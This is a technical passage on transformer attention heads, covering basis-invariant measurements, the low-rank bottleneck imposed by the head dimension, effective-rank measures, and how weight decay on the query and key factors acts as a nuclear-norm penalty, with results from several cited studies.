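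The most direct remedy is to remove a head's output and measure how much the model's output changes. Equivalent models always give the same result, and in all 66 audits they had the same top three heads. This method requires one extra run of the model per head, or 144 runs for GPT-2 small.

Balancing the factors first takes less computation. Multiplying W_Q by √(||W_K||_F / ||W_Q||_F) and W_K by the inverse gives both the same norm; for example, norms of 1 and 4 both become 2. Any two versions that differ only in scale then have identical weights and gradients. This also restored full agreement in the 66 audits, but it does not undo other changes of basis. Making the two Gram matrices equal, as TransformerLens' make_even method does, would undo those too, except for a rotation or reflection, which does not affect the norm of a gradient.

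The third remedy measures the gradient of the product instead of the gradients of its factors. Write G_Q and G_K for the gradients of W_Q and W_K, P_Q and P_K for the Gram matrices W_Q W_Q^T and W_K W_K^T, and C for G_K W_K^T. The score is the square root of

trace(P_Q^-1 G_K G_K^T) + trace(P_K^-1 G_Q G_Q^T) − trace(P_K^-1 C^T P_Q^-1 C).

G_K equals W_Q Z, and the inverse of P_Q cancels the effect of W_Q's scale. The first term measures the part of Z along directions that the queries read, and the second measures the part along directions that the keys read. The third subtracts the part that the first two both count. If the weights are single numbers, each term is z² and the score is |z|.

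Kim proves that this score is the same in every head basis. It equals the norm of the loss gradient on the surface of matrices with rank d_head, so it excludes changes to the product that the two factors couldn't make. The proof requires the loss to depend on the factors only through their product. This holds for values and outputs. It also holds for queries and keys in standard attention if the matrices absorb the biases, but not under RoPE.

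An invariant score can still lead to poor pruning choices. In the four-round test with the paraphrase model, the balanced version reached 88.24%, slightly worse than the two unbalanced versions, which reached 89.22% and 89.95%.

### Which measurements depend on the head basis

Many measurements besides gradient norms depend on the basis, some more than others. In the table, a measurement in the middle row stays the same if M and N are rotations or reflections, but not if they stretch some directions more than others. The factored-matrix methods described earlier can compute the invariants in the first row without forming a full product.

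| What leaves the measurement unchanged | Measurements of weights | Measurements of activations and gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of head basis | Rank, eigenvalues, singular values and norm of W_QK or W_OV; composition scores; the subspaces that the head reads and writes | Attention scores; the head's output; the effect of removing the head; the product score above |
| Rotations and reflections only | Norm and singular values of W_Q, W_K, W_V or W_O alone | Length of a key; cosine between two keys in one head; norm of one factor's gradient |
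| Neither | Single entries or rows of W_Q, W_K or W_V | One coordinate of a key; cosine between keys in different heads; the effect of deleting one coordinate |

Cosines between keys in different heads are in the last row because each head has its own M, and rotating only one head's keys changes the angle between them and another head's keys. Yao and colleagues criticise published comparisons between heads for this reason.

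The effect of deleting one coordinate depends on the basis. In the example head from the first section, which has d_model = 3 and d_head = 2, deleting the second coordinate of queries and keys changes W_QK by a matrix of norm 3.16 in the original basis. After the change of basis by M, the norm is 3.87. Kim proves that the norm can take any value at or above the smallest nonzero singular value of W_QK, which is 1.16 here.

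The table applies to heads like those in GPT-2. With RoPE, the measurements in the middle row still vary because each plane has its own scale.

Invariant measurements can reveal a lot about a model. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) applied the composition score to every pair of components, including neurons, and grouped heads into communities by their connections. Removing one community reduced the model's ability to copy text from its context by 94.7%.

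### Changing the basis of the residual stream

The residual stream has a basis of its own. Suppose we describe each residual vector x by new coordinates x′, where x = Sx′ and S is an invertible d_model by d_model matrix. The OV matrix takes in a residual vector and returns another, so it becomes S^-1 W_OV S. The QK matrix takes in two residual vectors and returns a number:

x^T W_QK y = x′^T (S^T W_QK S) y′.

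If the residual coordinates are changed by an invertible matrix S, so that x = Sx', then W_OV becomes S^-1 W_OV S and W_QK becomes S^T W_QK S. The change to W_OV preserves its eigenvalues, because if W_OV v = λv, then S^-1 v is an eigenvector of the new matrix with the same λ. The change to W_QK generally doesn't preserve eigenvalues. The product W_QK y is a list of coefficients for scoring x, not a residual vector, so calling it a multiple of y assumes a particular choice of units for the residual coordinates.

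The 3 by 3 product from the first section, with rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (2, 4, 1), can serve as either kind of matrix. Let S double the first coordinate and leave the other two unchanged.

| | Original matrix | As an OV matrix, S^-1 W S | As a QK matrix, S^T W S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nonzero eigenvalues | 3.73 and 0.27 | 3.73 and 0.27 | 5 and 2 |
| Squared Frobenius norm | 28 | 39.25 | 58 |

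Bento lists the eigenvalues of the QK matrix among a head's invariants. They do not change under changes of head basis, or under rotations of the residual stream, since the transpose of a rotation is its inverse.

A general S preserves the function only in idealised networks like those in *Contravariance Theory* (2026), because the layer normalisation in GPT-2 allows only rotations. Analyses of real models can still involve such a change, since folding the normalisation gains into the weights transforms W_QK with the diagonal matrix of gains as S. The QK eigenvalues therefore depend on whether the software folds the gains. OV eigenvalues can change too, because folding multiplies only the input side of the OV matrix by the gains. Extending the QK matrix to tokens, as Elhage and colleagues did, avoids the dependence on S, because the embedding matrix W_E becomes S^-1 W_E and S cancels in W_E^T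 W_QK W_E.

If W is symmetric, meaning it equals its transpose, then S^T W S has as many positive, negative and zero eigenvalues as W for any invertible S. This is Sylvester's law of inertia. The QK matrix is usually not symmetric, but the average of W_QK and its transpose is. This symmetric part determines a token's score with itself when there are no biases or rotations.

Unfortunately, these counts say almost nothing about an individual head. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, computed them for all 9,512 heads in 14 models. Every head had d_head positive eigenvalues, d_head negative ones, and zeros for the rest. A short identity explains why:

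q^T k = |q + k|² / 4 − |q − k|² / 4.

With d_head = 64, the right side has 64 squares with a plus sign and 64 with a minus sign. If the 128 rows of W_Q and W_K are linearly independent, Sylvester's law implies that there are 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues.

An earlier study by Migliarini found many negative eigenvalues in one GPT-2 head and suggested that they made the head suppress attention from a token to itself. Every head has just as many negative eigenvalues, so their number can't explain what is special about that head, but their sizes might. O'Desky found that the positive eigenvalues clearly outweighed the negative ones in 57.4% of heads, and the reverse in 14.1%. Rotations of the residual stream leave these sizes unchanged, but other changes of basis can alter them while preserving the counts.

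## What a small head dimension prevents a model from learning

Changing a head's basis does not alter its QK matrix, but the head dimension limits which QK matrices a head can have, because their rank is at most d_head. Some earlier forms of attention did not have this limit. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) added attention to an older type of translation network. Their attention compared a vector x for the current state of the translation with a vector y for each source word. One scoring function was x^T W y, where W was a full learned matrix. Another was the dot product x^T y, which is equivalent to setting W to the identity matrix. The vectors had 1,000 coordinates, so both functions allowed a rank of 1,000.

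Neither the dot product nor the full matrix always had the higher BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations. When the network attended to the whole source sentence, the dot product scored 18.6 and the full matrix 17.3. When it attended only to a window around a predicted position, the dot product scored 18.0 and the full matrix 19.0.

### From one full matrix to two thin ones

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and replaced the full matrix with the factors W_Q and W_K. Its base model has a width of 512 and eight heads per layer, and d_head is the width divided by the number of heads, 512/8 = 64. Under this rule, a layer's query and key weights contain 2 × 512² = 524,288 numbers however many heads it has. Eight full matrices would contain 2.1 million. The eight heads together also take about as much computation as one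 head of full width.

A head whose QK matrix has rank at most 64 cannot compute the plain similarity score x^T y, because that score requires the 512 by 512 identity matrix, which has rank 512. Even the closest rank-64 matrix misses seven-eighths of the identity's squared Frobenius norm. Eight heads could have QK matrices that add up to the identity, but the layer never adds their scores, because each head applies softmax to its own scores before the outputs are summed.

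Vaswani and colleagues tested the trade-off on English-to-German translation by changing the number of heads while keeping the amount of computation constant.

| Heads | d_head | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 128 | 25.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 25.8 |
| 16 | 32 | 25.8 |
| 32 | 16 | 25.4 |

The single full-rank head did worst, but shrinking only the queries and keys also hurt. With eight heads and 64-dimensional values, cutting the queries and keys from 64 to 16 dimensions lowered the score from 25.8 to 25.1, though it also removed about a tenth of the model's weights.

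### Head size and sequence length

*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) first stated the problem as a theorem. Suppose n tokens have linearly independent residual vectors and d_head is at least n. Then, for any n by n table of positive attention weights in which each row sums to one, some choice of W_Q and W_K produces exactly that table, and the proof shows how to construct these matrices.

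1. Put the residual vectors in the columns of a matrix X. The table of scores is then X^T W_QK X.
2. Take the logarithm of every desired attention weight, multiply it by √d_head, and call the resulting table L. If the scores equal L, the softmax step returns the desired weights.
3. Since the residual vectors are independent, X⁺ = (X^T X)^-1 X^T exists, and X⁺X is the identity. Set W_QK = (X⁺)^T L X⁺, which gives X^T W_QK X = L.
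4. L is n by n, so this W_QK has rank at most n and splits into two factors with an inner dimension of d_head.

For the opposite case, Bhojanapalli and colleagues give an example with two tokens whose residual vectors are the single numbers 1 and 0. The second token's query is zero whatever the weights are, so it must attend equally to both tokens and can't split its attention 75 to 25. This example shrinks the residual stream along with the head, so it doesn't isolate the effect of head size.

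Adding a constant to a whole row of scores doesn't change softmax's output, so the scores only have to match the table L up to one constant per row. The choice of constants can lower the required rank by at most one. Some tables therefore need a d_head of n − 1, which is enough for any table.

The theorem is limited to a single sequence, and the weights may depend on that sequence, whereas a trained head has to use the same weights on every text. It also concerns only whether one head can reproduce arbitrary attention patterns exactly. It doesn't establish whether several small heads could produce the same output together, or whether useful patterns need so much rank. GPT-2 small works with contexts of up to 1,024 tokens, even though its 64-dimensional heads are far below the theorem's threshold.

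A second theorem shows that a whole layer of h heads, each larger than d_model/h, can compute functions that h heads of the usual size cannot. The proof gives all the large heads the same QK matrix, with a rank too high for any small head. The same conclusion follows from the earlier result that equal outputs imply equal products. But enlarging the heads without reducing their number adds weights, and the theorem does not establish that higher rank is the best use of those weights.

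Bhojanapalli and colleagues then trained versions of BERT with the head size fixed independently of the number of heads. They recommend a head size equal to the sequence length, which was 128 for most of BERT's pretraining. The table includes two tests, SQuAD (answering questions about a paragraph) and MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

| d_model | Heads | d_head | Parameters | SQuAD F1 | MNLI accuracy |
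|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 128 | 336 million | 90.89 | 85.0 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 336 million | 90.61 | 84.5 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 32 | 336 million | 90.45 | 84.4 |
| 512 | 8 | 32 | 130 million | 88.53 | 82.5 |
| 512 | 8 | 128 | 168 million | 89.60 | 83.5 |
| 512 | 8 | 256 | 218 million | 90.33 | 83.9 |
| 512 | 16 | 128 | 218 million | 90.43 | 83.9 |
| 512 | 32 | 128 | 319 million | 90.95 | 84.9 |

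The model in the last row slightly beats the standard 16-head BERT at half its width, but the wide model does just as well with eight heads instead of 16. The most informative comparison is between the two models with 218 million parameters, because one has twice as many heads and the other has heads twice as large. Their results are almost identical, which suggests that above 128 dimensions the total size of the heads mattered more than the rank of each.

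The language-modelling experiment did not follow the sequence-length rule. It used 32-dimensional heads on texts of up to 256 tokens, and a model of width 256 with many such heads still outperformed standard models of width 512. Separating head size from width seems useful, but these results give little reason to tie head size to sequence length.

### One large head against many small ones

In *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (2024), revised as *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* (2025), Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna found a task for which extra heads can't make up for low rank. Its input is a set of points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, plus a query point y, and the layer must return the point closest to y. For unit vectors, |x − y|² = 2 − 2x^T y, so the closest point is the one with the largest dot product with y.

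One head with d_head = d solves this easily. Its QK matrix is a large multiple of the identity, which makes softmax put nearly all its weight on the closest point, and its OV matrix is the identity, which copies that point to the output. The same weights work for any number of points.

A small head has trouble telling two candidates apart because their difference is spread thinly over all the coordinates. Suppose d = 512 and the layer must choose between two random points. A head that compares only 64 coordinates picks the right one about 61% of the time, and a head that compares 256 does so about 75% of the time.

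Adding more such heads produces a majority for the right answer, but the layer cannot select the majority answer. If 61 of 100 heads return the first point and 39 return the second, their average is a blend of the two. Giving the heads different output weights can help, but the number of heads needed soon becomes enormous.

Amsel and colleagues prove this for two perpendicular points in random directions. To bring the mean squared error down to ε, the number of r-dimensional heads must grow at least as a power of d/r, with an exponent proportional to 1/ε. For errors of order 1/d or less, the number must exceed

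C × 2^(d − (r+1) log₂(2d/r)),

where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. With d = 512 and r = 64, this is C × 2^252. Returning the midpoint every time gives an error of 0.5.

The proof allows each small head to have an OV matrix of any rank and to compute its attention weights by any function of the full query point and the r-dimensional keys, including functions that use RoPE or additive position vectors. The difficulty therefore lies in how much information about each candidate the keys can hold, and a better formula for combining queries and keys can't remove it.

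The bound depends on the data having no preferred directions. If the points all lay in a 64-dimensional subspace, a 64-dimensional head could compare them perfectly. The bound also covers only a single layer. With two layers, Amsel and colleagues show that about d³/ε² heads of dimension one are enough to choose between two points. They label each point so that the second layer can count the first layer's votes and look up the winner. Counting votes among more points seems to require a larger model, and they conjecture that no low-rank transformer of fixed size can work for every number of points, however many layers it has.

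They also trained complete transformers, with MLPs and normalisation, on a version of the task with 16 points in 64 dimensions, where each position had to find the point farthest from its own. One-layer models needed full-rank heads, and 32-dimensional heads failed even with 64 times as many attention weights. Extra layers helped models with smaller heads, but these still performed worse than models with full-rank heads.

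### Inferring a linear rule from a prompt

Nearest-neighbour search is an artificial test, but the same limit appears in a task that researchers often use to study learning from examples. In in-context linear regression, the prompt lists input vectors together with the outputs of a hidden linear rule:

x_1, w^T x_1, x_2, w^T x_2, ..., x_N.

The model must predict w^T x_N. Each prompt has a new random w, so the model cannot memorise the rule during training and has to infer it from the earlier pairs.

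Gradient descent shows why comparing whole vectors would help. One step on the examples, starting from a guess of zero for w, predicts a multiple of the sum of (w^T x_i)(x_i^T x_N). As in attention, this is a weighted sum of the known outputs w^T x_i, and the weights are the dot products x_i^T x_N between inputs. Trained models may use other methods, but any method has to retain information about every input dimension, since each coordinate of w affects the answer.

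Amsel and colleagues repeated a well-known version of this experiment with 20-dimensional inputs and 12-layer models. The original model had a width of 256 and eight heads, so its 32-dimensional heads were large enough for the inputs. At a width of 48, models with one or two heads still did well, but those with eight or 16 heads, of six or three dimensions each, did much worse. The models of width 48 all had the same number of parameters, but the one-head model had fewer effective weights than the eight- and 16-head models it outperformed, by Morrow's count of redundant weights.

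Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, tested how large the head dimension must be. They trained six-layer models with eight heads and varied the width, the head dimension and the input dimension. The models became accurate only once d_head was close to the input dimension. So d_head should be compared with the input dimension, which can be much smaller than d_model.

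Giving every head a full QK matrix would remove this limit but require many more weights. Kuang and colleagues instead tried two kinds of structured matrix that have high rank but relatively few weights.

A block tensor train (BTT) matrix of width 256 arranges the coordinates in a 16 by 16 grid, multiplies each row by its own 16 by 16 matrix, and then does the same for each column. Every output can depend on every input, and the whole matrix can have full rank.

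A multi-level low-rank (MLR) matrix is a sum of low-rank matrices at several scales. The first covers the whole vector, the second has separate blocks for the two halves, the third has blocks for the quarters, and so on. The table compares the options for one of eight heads at a width of 256. The MLR matrix in the table has four levels and blocks of rank 8.

| Form of the QK matrix | Weights | Maximum rank |
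|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 65,536 | 256 |
| Two thin factors, d_head = 32 | 16,384 | 32 |
| MLR | 16,384 | 120 |
| BTT | 8,192 | 256 |

On 64-dimensional regression at this width, both structures had lower error than standard attention for the same training compute, whether the standard model had one head or eight. When the width was varied, eight standard heads failed even at width 512, while one full-rank head succeeded at 512 and eight BTT heads succeeded at 256.

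Structured heads need longer queries and keys than thin factors do, because a score of rank 256 can't be a dot product between vectors with fewer than 256 entries. Comparing two tokens therefore takes more computation, and a model that generates text has to store more numbers per token. The weight counts don't include either of these. Kuang and colleagues' code was slower than standard attention, but their methods still did better on regression at equal running time.

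For language modelling, they instead used the MLR structure to spend less computation on distant tokens. They divided each text of 1,024 characters into halves, quarters and smaller blocks, down to eight characters. The model compares two characters in the same smallest block using all 64 coordinates of the query and key, but it uses only 32 for two characters in different halves. By their formula, computing the table of scores takes about 60% of the usual multiplications.

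These models had lower loss than standard attention with the same compute at all four widths from 256 to 768. They also beat models that attend only to nearby text. But the gain can't come from removing the rank limit, because almost every pair of characters had a lower-rank score than in standard attention. Any harm from the lower rank was evidently smaller than the benefit of the computation it saved. Kuang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck does not seem to hurt language modelling.

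### Why language models manage with small heads

The width of large language models has grown much faster than their head dimension. The original transformer had 64-dimensional heads at a width of 512. Amsel and colleagues list 128 dimensions at a width of 12,288 for GPT-3, and 256 at 18,432 for Google's PaLM. A GPT-3 head therefore compares tokens in a subspace with about 1% as many dimensions as the residual stream.

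The success of these models is strong evidence that good language modelling doesn't require full-rank heads, but weaker evidence that 128 dimensions is the best choice. Amsel and colleagues point out that standard libraries such as PyTorch build in the rule that ties head size to the number of heads, which has probably discouraged people from testing alternatives.

Text may require less precise comparisons than the nearest-neighbour task. Suppose each of 50,000 tokens has a random key of 128 numbers, each either 1 or −1. A query equal to one token's key scores 128 with that token and usually between −23 and 23 with any other. The head can find the right token by a wide margin, and the dimension it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. In the nearest-neighbour task, the right and wrong answers are both almost perpendicular to the query, so dropping coordinates can easily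 change which one scores higher.

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) uses random keys of this kind to study how many relations a layer can store. A relation is a fact such as "token A should attend to token B". Adler finds that many small heads can store more relations than a few large ones when the total key dimension (the number of heads times d_head) is held fixed. This holds even if each token has only one target, so the advantage doesn't come from attending to several things at once.

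The reason is interference between relations stored in the same QK matrix. When there are many more tokens than residual dimensions, the tokens' vectors overlap, so each relation adds noise to the scores for the others. Spreading the relations over more heads reduces the noise in each. In Adler's simplified model, which takes the highest score from any head, the best number of heads grows in proportion to the number of tokens divided by d_model. Adler saw the same advantage for small heads in a complete one-layer transformer trained with GPT-2's token embeddings.

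These results are compatible with those of Amsel and colleagues because the tasks differ. Looking up a stored relation requires identifying which token a head has found, while nearest-neighbour search requires ranking candidates by small differences in every direction. Adding heads helps with lookup but is a very inefficient way to rank candidates. Adding layers helps with both, though the only proof for ranking covers two candidates.

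The experiments on text are consistent with this. A single full-rank head was the worst option for translation, and reducing BERT's heads from 128 to 32 dimensions lowered its score by less than one point on either test. Heads of 64 or 128 dimensions therefore look adequate for most language tasks. A few tasks could still need finer comparisons without much effect on an average score, and the controlled experiments used much smaller models than those in use today. Kuang and colleagues expect full-rank scoring to be more useful for scientific data, such as solutions to differential equations, where the inputs can have many dimensions that all matter, but their own tests of it covered only regression.

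## How many dimensions trained heads use

GPT-2 small's QK and OV matrices have rank at most 64, the head dimension, but a trained head might need far fewer dimensions. Counting nonzero singular values doesn't show how many it needs, because training almost never makes one exactly zero. Researchers instead use measures of effective rank, which estimate how many singular values are large enough to matter. The results depend on the measure and on how the model was trained. One influence is weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) showed that decay on two separate factors acts as a penalty on the rank of their product.

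### Measures of effective rank

Suppose a matrix has singular values 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. They sum to 16, and their squares sum to 85.5.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Number of nonzero singular values | 6 |
| Share of the sum | Fewest values that make up 95% of the sum | 5 |
| Count above a threshold | Values at least a tenth as large as the largest | 4 |
| Entropy-based rank | e^H, where H is the entropy of the values divided by their sum | 3.8 |
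| Share of squares | Fewest values that make up 90% of the sum of squares | 2 |
| Stable rank | Sum of squares divided by the largest square | 1.3 |

The entropy-based rank is e^H, where H is the sum of −p log p and each p is a singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values, here 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/32. If n values are equal and the rest are zero, e^H is exactly n. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this measure and the stable rank both lie between 1 and the true rank. Names vary between papers. The entropy in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) uses squared singular values, which would lower the result in the table from 3.8 to 2.1.

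The measures can disagree much more than this. If a head has one singular value of 8 and 63 values of 1, its stable rank is 2, but its entropy-based rank is 56. A report that a head "uses two dimensions" therefore means little unless it also defines the measure.

### The product and its random baseline

Effective rank is independent of the head basis only if it is computed from the product W_QK. For any W_K of full rank, some change of head basis makes its rows perpendicular and equally long, which makes all its singular values equal. W_Q then has the same singular values as W_QK, up to a constant multiple. Another basis could swap the roles of W_Q and W_K. If the factors are balanced, each has singular values equal to the square roots of the product's, so both look less concentrated than the product. With the list above, each factor would have a stable rank of 2, compared with 1.3 for the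 product.

The result also needs a baseline, because the singular values of a random product are already uneven. Suppose W_Q and W_K have independent random entries, as they do before training, and let c = d_head/d_model. The squared singular values of W_QK are the eigenvalues of the product of the two Gram matrices. For large matrices, random matrix theory gives their range. Divided by their mean, they lie between the two values of

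(1 + z)(1 + cz)² / z

at the roots of 2cz² + cz − 1 = 0. In GPT-2 small, c is 1/12, the roots are about 2.21 and −2.71, and the range is 0.38 to 2.04. The largest singular value is therefore about 2.3 times the smallest. A single random factor is more even, with a ratio of 1.8.

An untrained head of this size has a stable rank of about 32 out of 64. Its entropy-based rank is about 63, and 60 singular values make up 95% of the sum. So a trained head with a stable rank of 25 has changed much less than a comparison with 64 would suggest. The chance level Wang uses for composition scores can't replace the untrained head as a baseline, because it randomly rotates a head's directions but keeps its singular values.

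### Why weight decay favours low rank

In plain gradient descent, weight decay of strength λ has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2)(||W_Q||_F² + ||W_K||_F²).

This penalty depends on the head basis. In the 3-dimensional example from the first section, half the sum of the squared norms is 7 in the original basis and 18.4 after changing the basis by M. Since the rest of the loss depends only on the product, gradient descent can reduce the total by changing the basis alone. The lowest half-sum it can reach this way is the nuclear norm of the product, which is 6.32 in the example. The proof uses the singular value decomposition W_QK = U S V^T.

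1. The sum of the singular values is trace(U^T W_Q^T W_K V), the sum of the products of matching entries in W_Q U and W_K V.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ||W_Q U||_F ||W_K V||_F. Multiplying by U or V can't increase a norm, so it is also at most ||W_Q||_F ||W_K||_F.
3. The product of two numbers is never more than half the sum of their squares. The nuclear norm is therefore at most half of ||W_Q||_F² + ||W_K||_F².
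4. The factors W_Q = √S U^T and W_K = √S V^T reach this limit, because the squared norm of each is the sum of the singular values.

Weight decay on the two factors therefore acts as a nuclear-norm penalty of strength λ on their product. The same argument holds for W_O and W_V.

Mathematicians already knew this inequality. Kobayashi and colleagues prove what it implies for training, starting with the points where training can stop. Let Z be the gradient of the unpenalised loss with respect to W_QK. At a stationary point, the gradients of the factors exactly cancel the decay:

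W_K Z^T = −λ W_Q, and W_Q Z = −λ W_K.

Multiplying the first equation on the right by W_Q^T and the second by W_K^T makes their left sides transposes of each other. The right sides, −λ W_Q W_Q^T and −λ W_K W_K^T, are symmetric, so they must be equal. Therefore W_Q W_Q^T = W_K W_K^T at every stationary point, which means the factors are balanced.

By a second theorem, a pair of factors is a local minimum of the loss with weight decay exactly when the factors are balanced and their product is a local minimum, among matrices of rank at most d_head, of the loss with the nuclear-norm penalty. Factoring the matrix therefore adds no bad minima, although training may still follow a different path and end at a different minimum.

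This matters even before training finishes. In the limit of very small steps, the loss contributes equally to the rates of change of W_Q W_Q^T and W_K W_K^T, so its contributions cancel in their difference. That leaves only the decay, which shrinks the difference in proportion to e^(−2λt). With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, the difference would halve about every 3,500 steps. If the weights stay bounded, the gap between the two penalised losses also shrinks exponentially to zero.

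These theorems select a set of preferred head bases rather than a single one, because applying the same rotation to a balanced head's queries and keys leaves the head balanced.

### A linear example

A simple case shows how the penalty removes directions. Suppose a model is trained to match a target matrix with singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The loss is half the squared Frobenius distance from the target, and λ = 0.3. Each singular value can be treated separately. With two factors, the best value w for a target s minimises (w − s)²/2 + λw, so w = s − λ, or zero if that is negative. With one merged matrix and ordinary weight decay, w instead minimises (w − s)²/2 + λw²/2, so w = s/(1 + λ).

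| Target singular value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate factors | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| One merged matrix | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

Weight decay on the merged matrix shrinks every singular value by the same proportion, so the measures of effective rank do not change. Weight decay on the separate factors subtracts the same amount from every singular value and eliminates the smallest. Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed this subtraction by training two 5 by 5 matrices. As they raised the weight decay strength λ, the singular values of the product fell to zero one after another.

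A more realistic model follows a similar rule. In *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025) analysed a single head with identical query and key matrices, trained on random inputs with weight decay. Their formula takes the target's spectrum after blurring by noise, subtracts a constant, and sets negative values to zero. It predicted the singular values in their simulations with Adam, including the share at zero. The number of dimensions the head uses also depends on the amount of data. When the target's singular values follow a power law, the head needs more examples to learn weaker directions.

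### Language models, Llama 2 and vision transformers

Real training uses AdamW, which combines Adam with a separate step that shrinks the weights. Adam rescales each weight's gradient individually, so the cancellation in the proof no longer holds exactly. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that AdamW's stopping points still match those of a loss with a penalty of strength λε, where ε is a small constant in Adam's formula. But in their language models λ was at most 0.25 and ε was 10^−8, so this penalty would be negligible. The evidence for an effect in practice is therefore mainly experimental.

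They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum, and varied weight decay only in the attention layers. They first tested a two-layer transformer that had to recall which of 20 tokens went with which partner. Higher decay balanced the factors sooner and lowered the rank of both products. It also lowered rank in 125-million-parameter language models trained on the Pile, a text collection, and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs. Even the common setting of 0.1 clearly lowered the ranks compared with no decay.

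In published models, Kobayashi and colleagues examined the balance between factors rather than rank. In Llama 2 7B and a pretrained vision transformer, most rows of W_Q had nearly the same norm as the matching rows of W_K, and the same was true of the columns of W_O and the rows of W_V. The nuclear norm of each product was also almost equal to half the sum of its factors' squared norms.

This is weak evidence that weight decay lowered the ranks. Random factors with equal norms and Llama 2 7B's dimensions have a nuclear norm of about 99% of the half-sum, because the rows of such wide matrices are nearly perpendicular. The matching row norms are more informative, but they don't establish that the ranks fell, because the product of balanced factors can have any spectrum.

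Llama 2 also uses rotary encoding, so W_Q^T W_K alone doesn't determine how its queries and keys affect the loss. Within each rotary plane, the permitted changes of basis can balance only the total size of the query rows against that of the key rows. The lowest penalty they can reach is the sum over planes of ||Q_j||_F ||K_j||_F, where Q_j contains the two query rows of plane j and K_j contains its two key rows. This penalty can still set entire planes to zero, but it isn't the nuclear norm. The original result holds for values and outputs, which are not rotated.

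Lower rank did not clearly harm the language models. The table gives their perplexity on held-out text for two levels of decay in the MLPs, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04.

| Decay in attention layers | 0 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP decay 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.71 | 11.68 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| MLP decay 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.65 | 11.62 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Lowering attention decay below 0.1 never improved the average at these MLP settings or at any of the three lower ones. The best model used a decay of 0.1 in attention and a stronger decay in the MLPs, so separate settings did help slightly. The experiment can't isolate the effect of rank, because decay also changes the size of the weights and the course of training.

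### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer models have much higher ranks at the same nominal weight decay. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters using the OLMo-2 and Llama-2 designs. They applied Kobayashi and colleagues' 95% measure to the two products in layers 5 and 15.

| Weight decay | QK matrix | OV matrix |
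|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual setting), OLMo-2 1B | Nearly full rank | Nearly full rank |
| 1.0, OLMo-2 1B | About half | Still close to full rank |
| Above 1.0, Llama-2 design | Already reduced at lower settings | Collapses, along with performance |

In the Llama-2 models, the OV rank stayed almost constant up to a decay of 1.0.

The difference from the 2024 results may come partly from total weight decay. At each step, AdamW shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ. Kobayashi and colleagues' language models trained for about 100,000 steps, over which decay alone, with λ = 0.1, would have shrunk the weights by a factor of nearly 300. The OLMo-2 runs with 20 tokens per parameter took about 10,000 steps at lower learning rates, so decay alone would have shrunk the weights by only about a fifth. Total decay can't be the whole explanation, because the public OLMo-2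 1B model is also nearly full rank after much longer training.

The contrast between the two products is also hard to explain with the nuclear norm. The theory fits the OV matrix best, because RoPE and OLMo-2's query-key normalisation affect only queries and keys, but the OV matrix responds less to weight decay than the QK matrix does.

Han and colleagues found that models trained with more weight decay than usual often learned new tasks better during fine-tuning, even when their original loss was slightly worse. They suggest that lower QK rank may contribute. However, these models also overfit less and had representations that a linear classifier could separate more easily, and the researchers did not test the effect of rank alone.

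Most other recent measurements cover the stored matrices of a whole layer, which combine all its heads and depend on each head's basis. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eleven GPT-2-style models in several languages. Entropy-based rank fell in the last few layers, most sharply for W_O and the MLP's second matrix. This suggests that late layers write along fewer directions, but it doesn't establish that the OV matrices of individual heads have lower rank.

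The optimiser also affects how many dimensions heads use. Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, makes the singular values of each update nearly equal. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports higher stable rank and entropy under Muon for queries, keys and values, and *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) also found flatter spectra. Chen and Luo (2025) show in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* that low rank can also arise without weight decay, for example from very small initial weights.

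### Singular directions as a basis for a head

The balanced factors W_Q = √S U^T and W_K = √S V^T also provide a standard head basis. Coordinate k of the query measures how far the receiving vector x points along u_k, the k-th column of U. Coordinate k of the key does the same for the source y and v_k. The score becomes

x^T W_QK y = Σ_k σ_k (x^T u_k)(v_k^T y).

Two equivalent models give the same terms if the singular values all differ. If two values are equal, any joint rotation of their directions within their plane is equally valid. If two values are close, a small change in the weights can mix their directions.

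For an OV matrix, the head reads the direction v_k and writes the corresponding direction u_k. Multiplying a direction by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens may suggest what the direction represents. Wang cites Millidge and Black's 2022 work as an example of reading weight matrices through their singular vectors. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applied the token-scoring method to heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B that earlier studies had linked to recalling facts.

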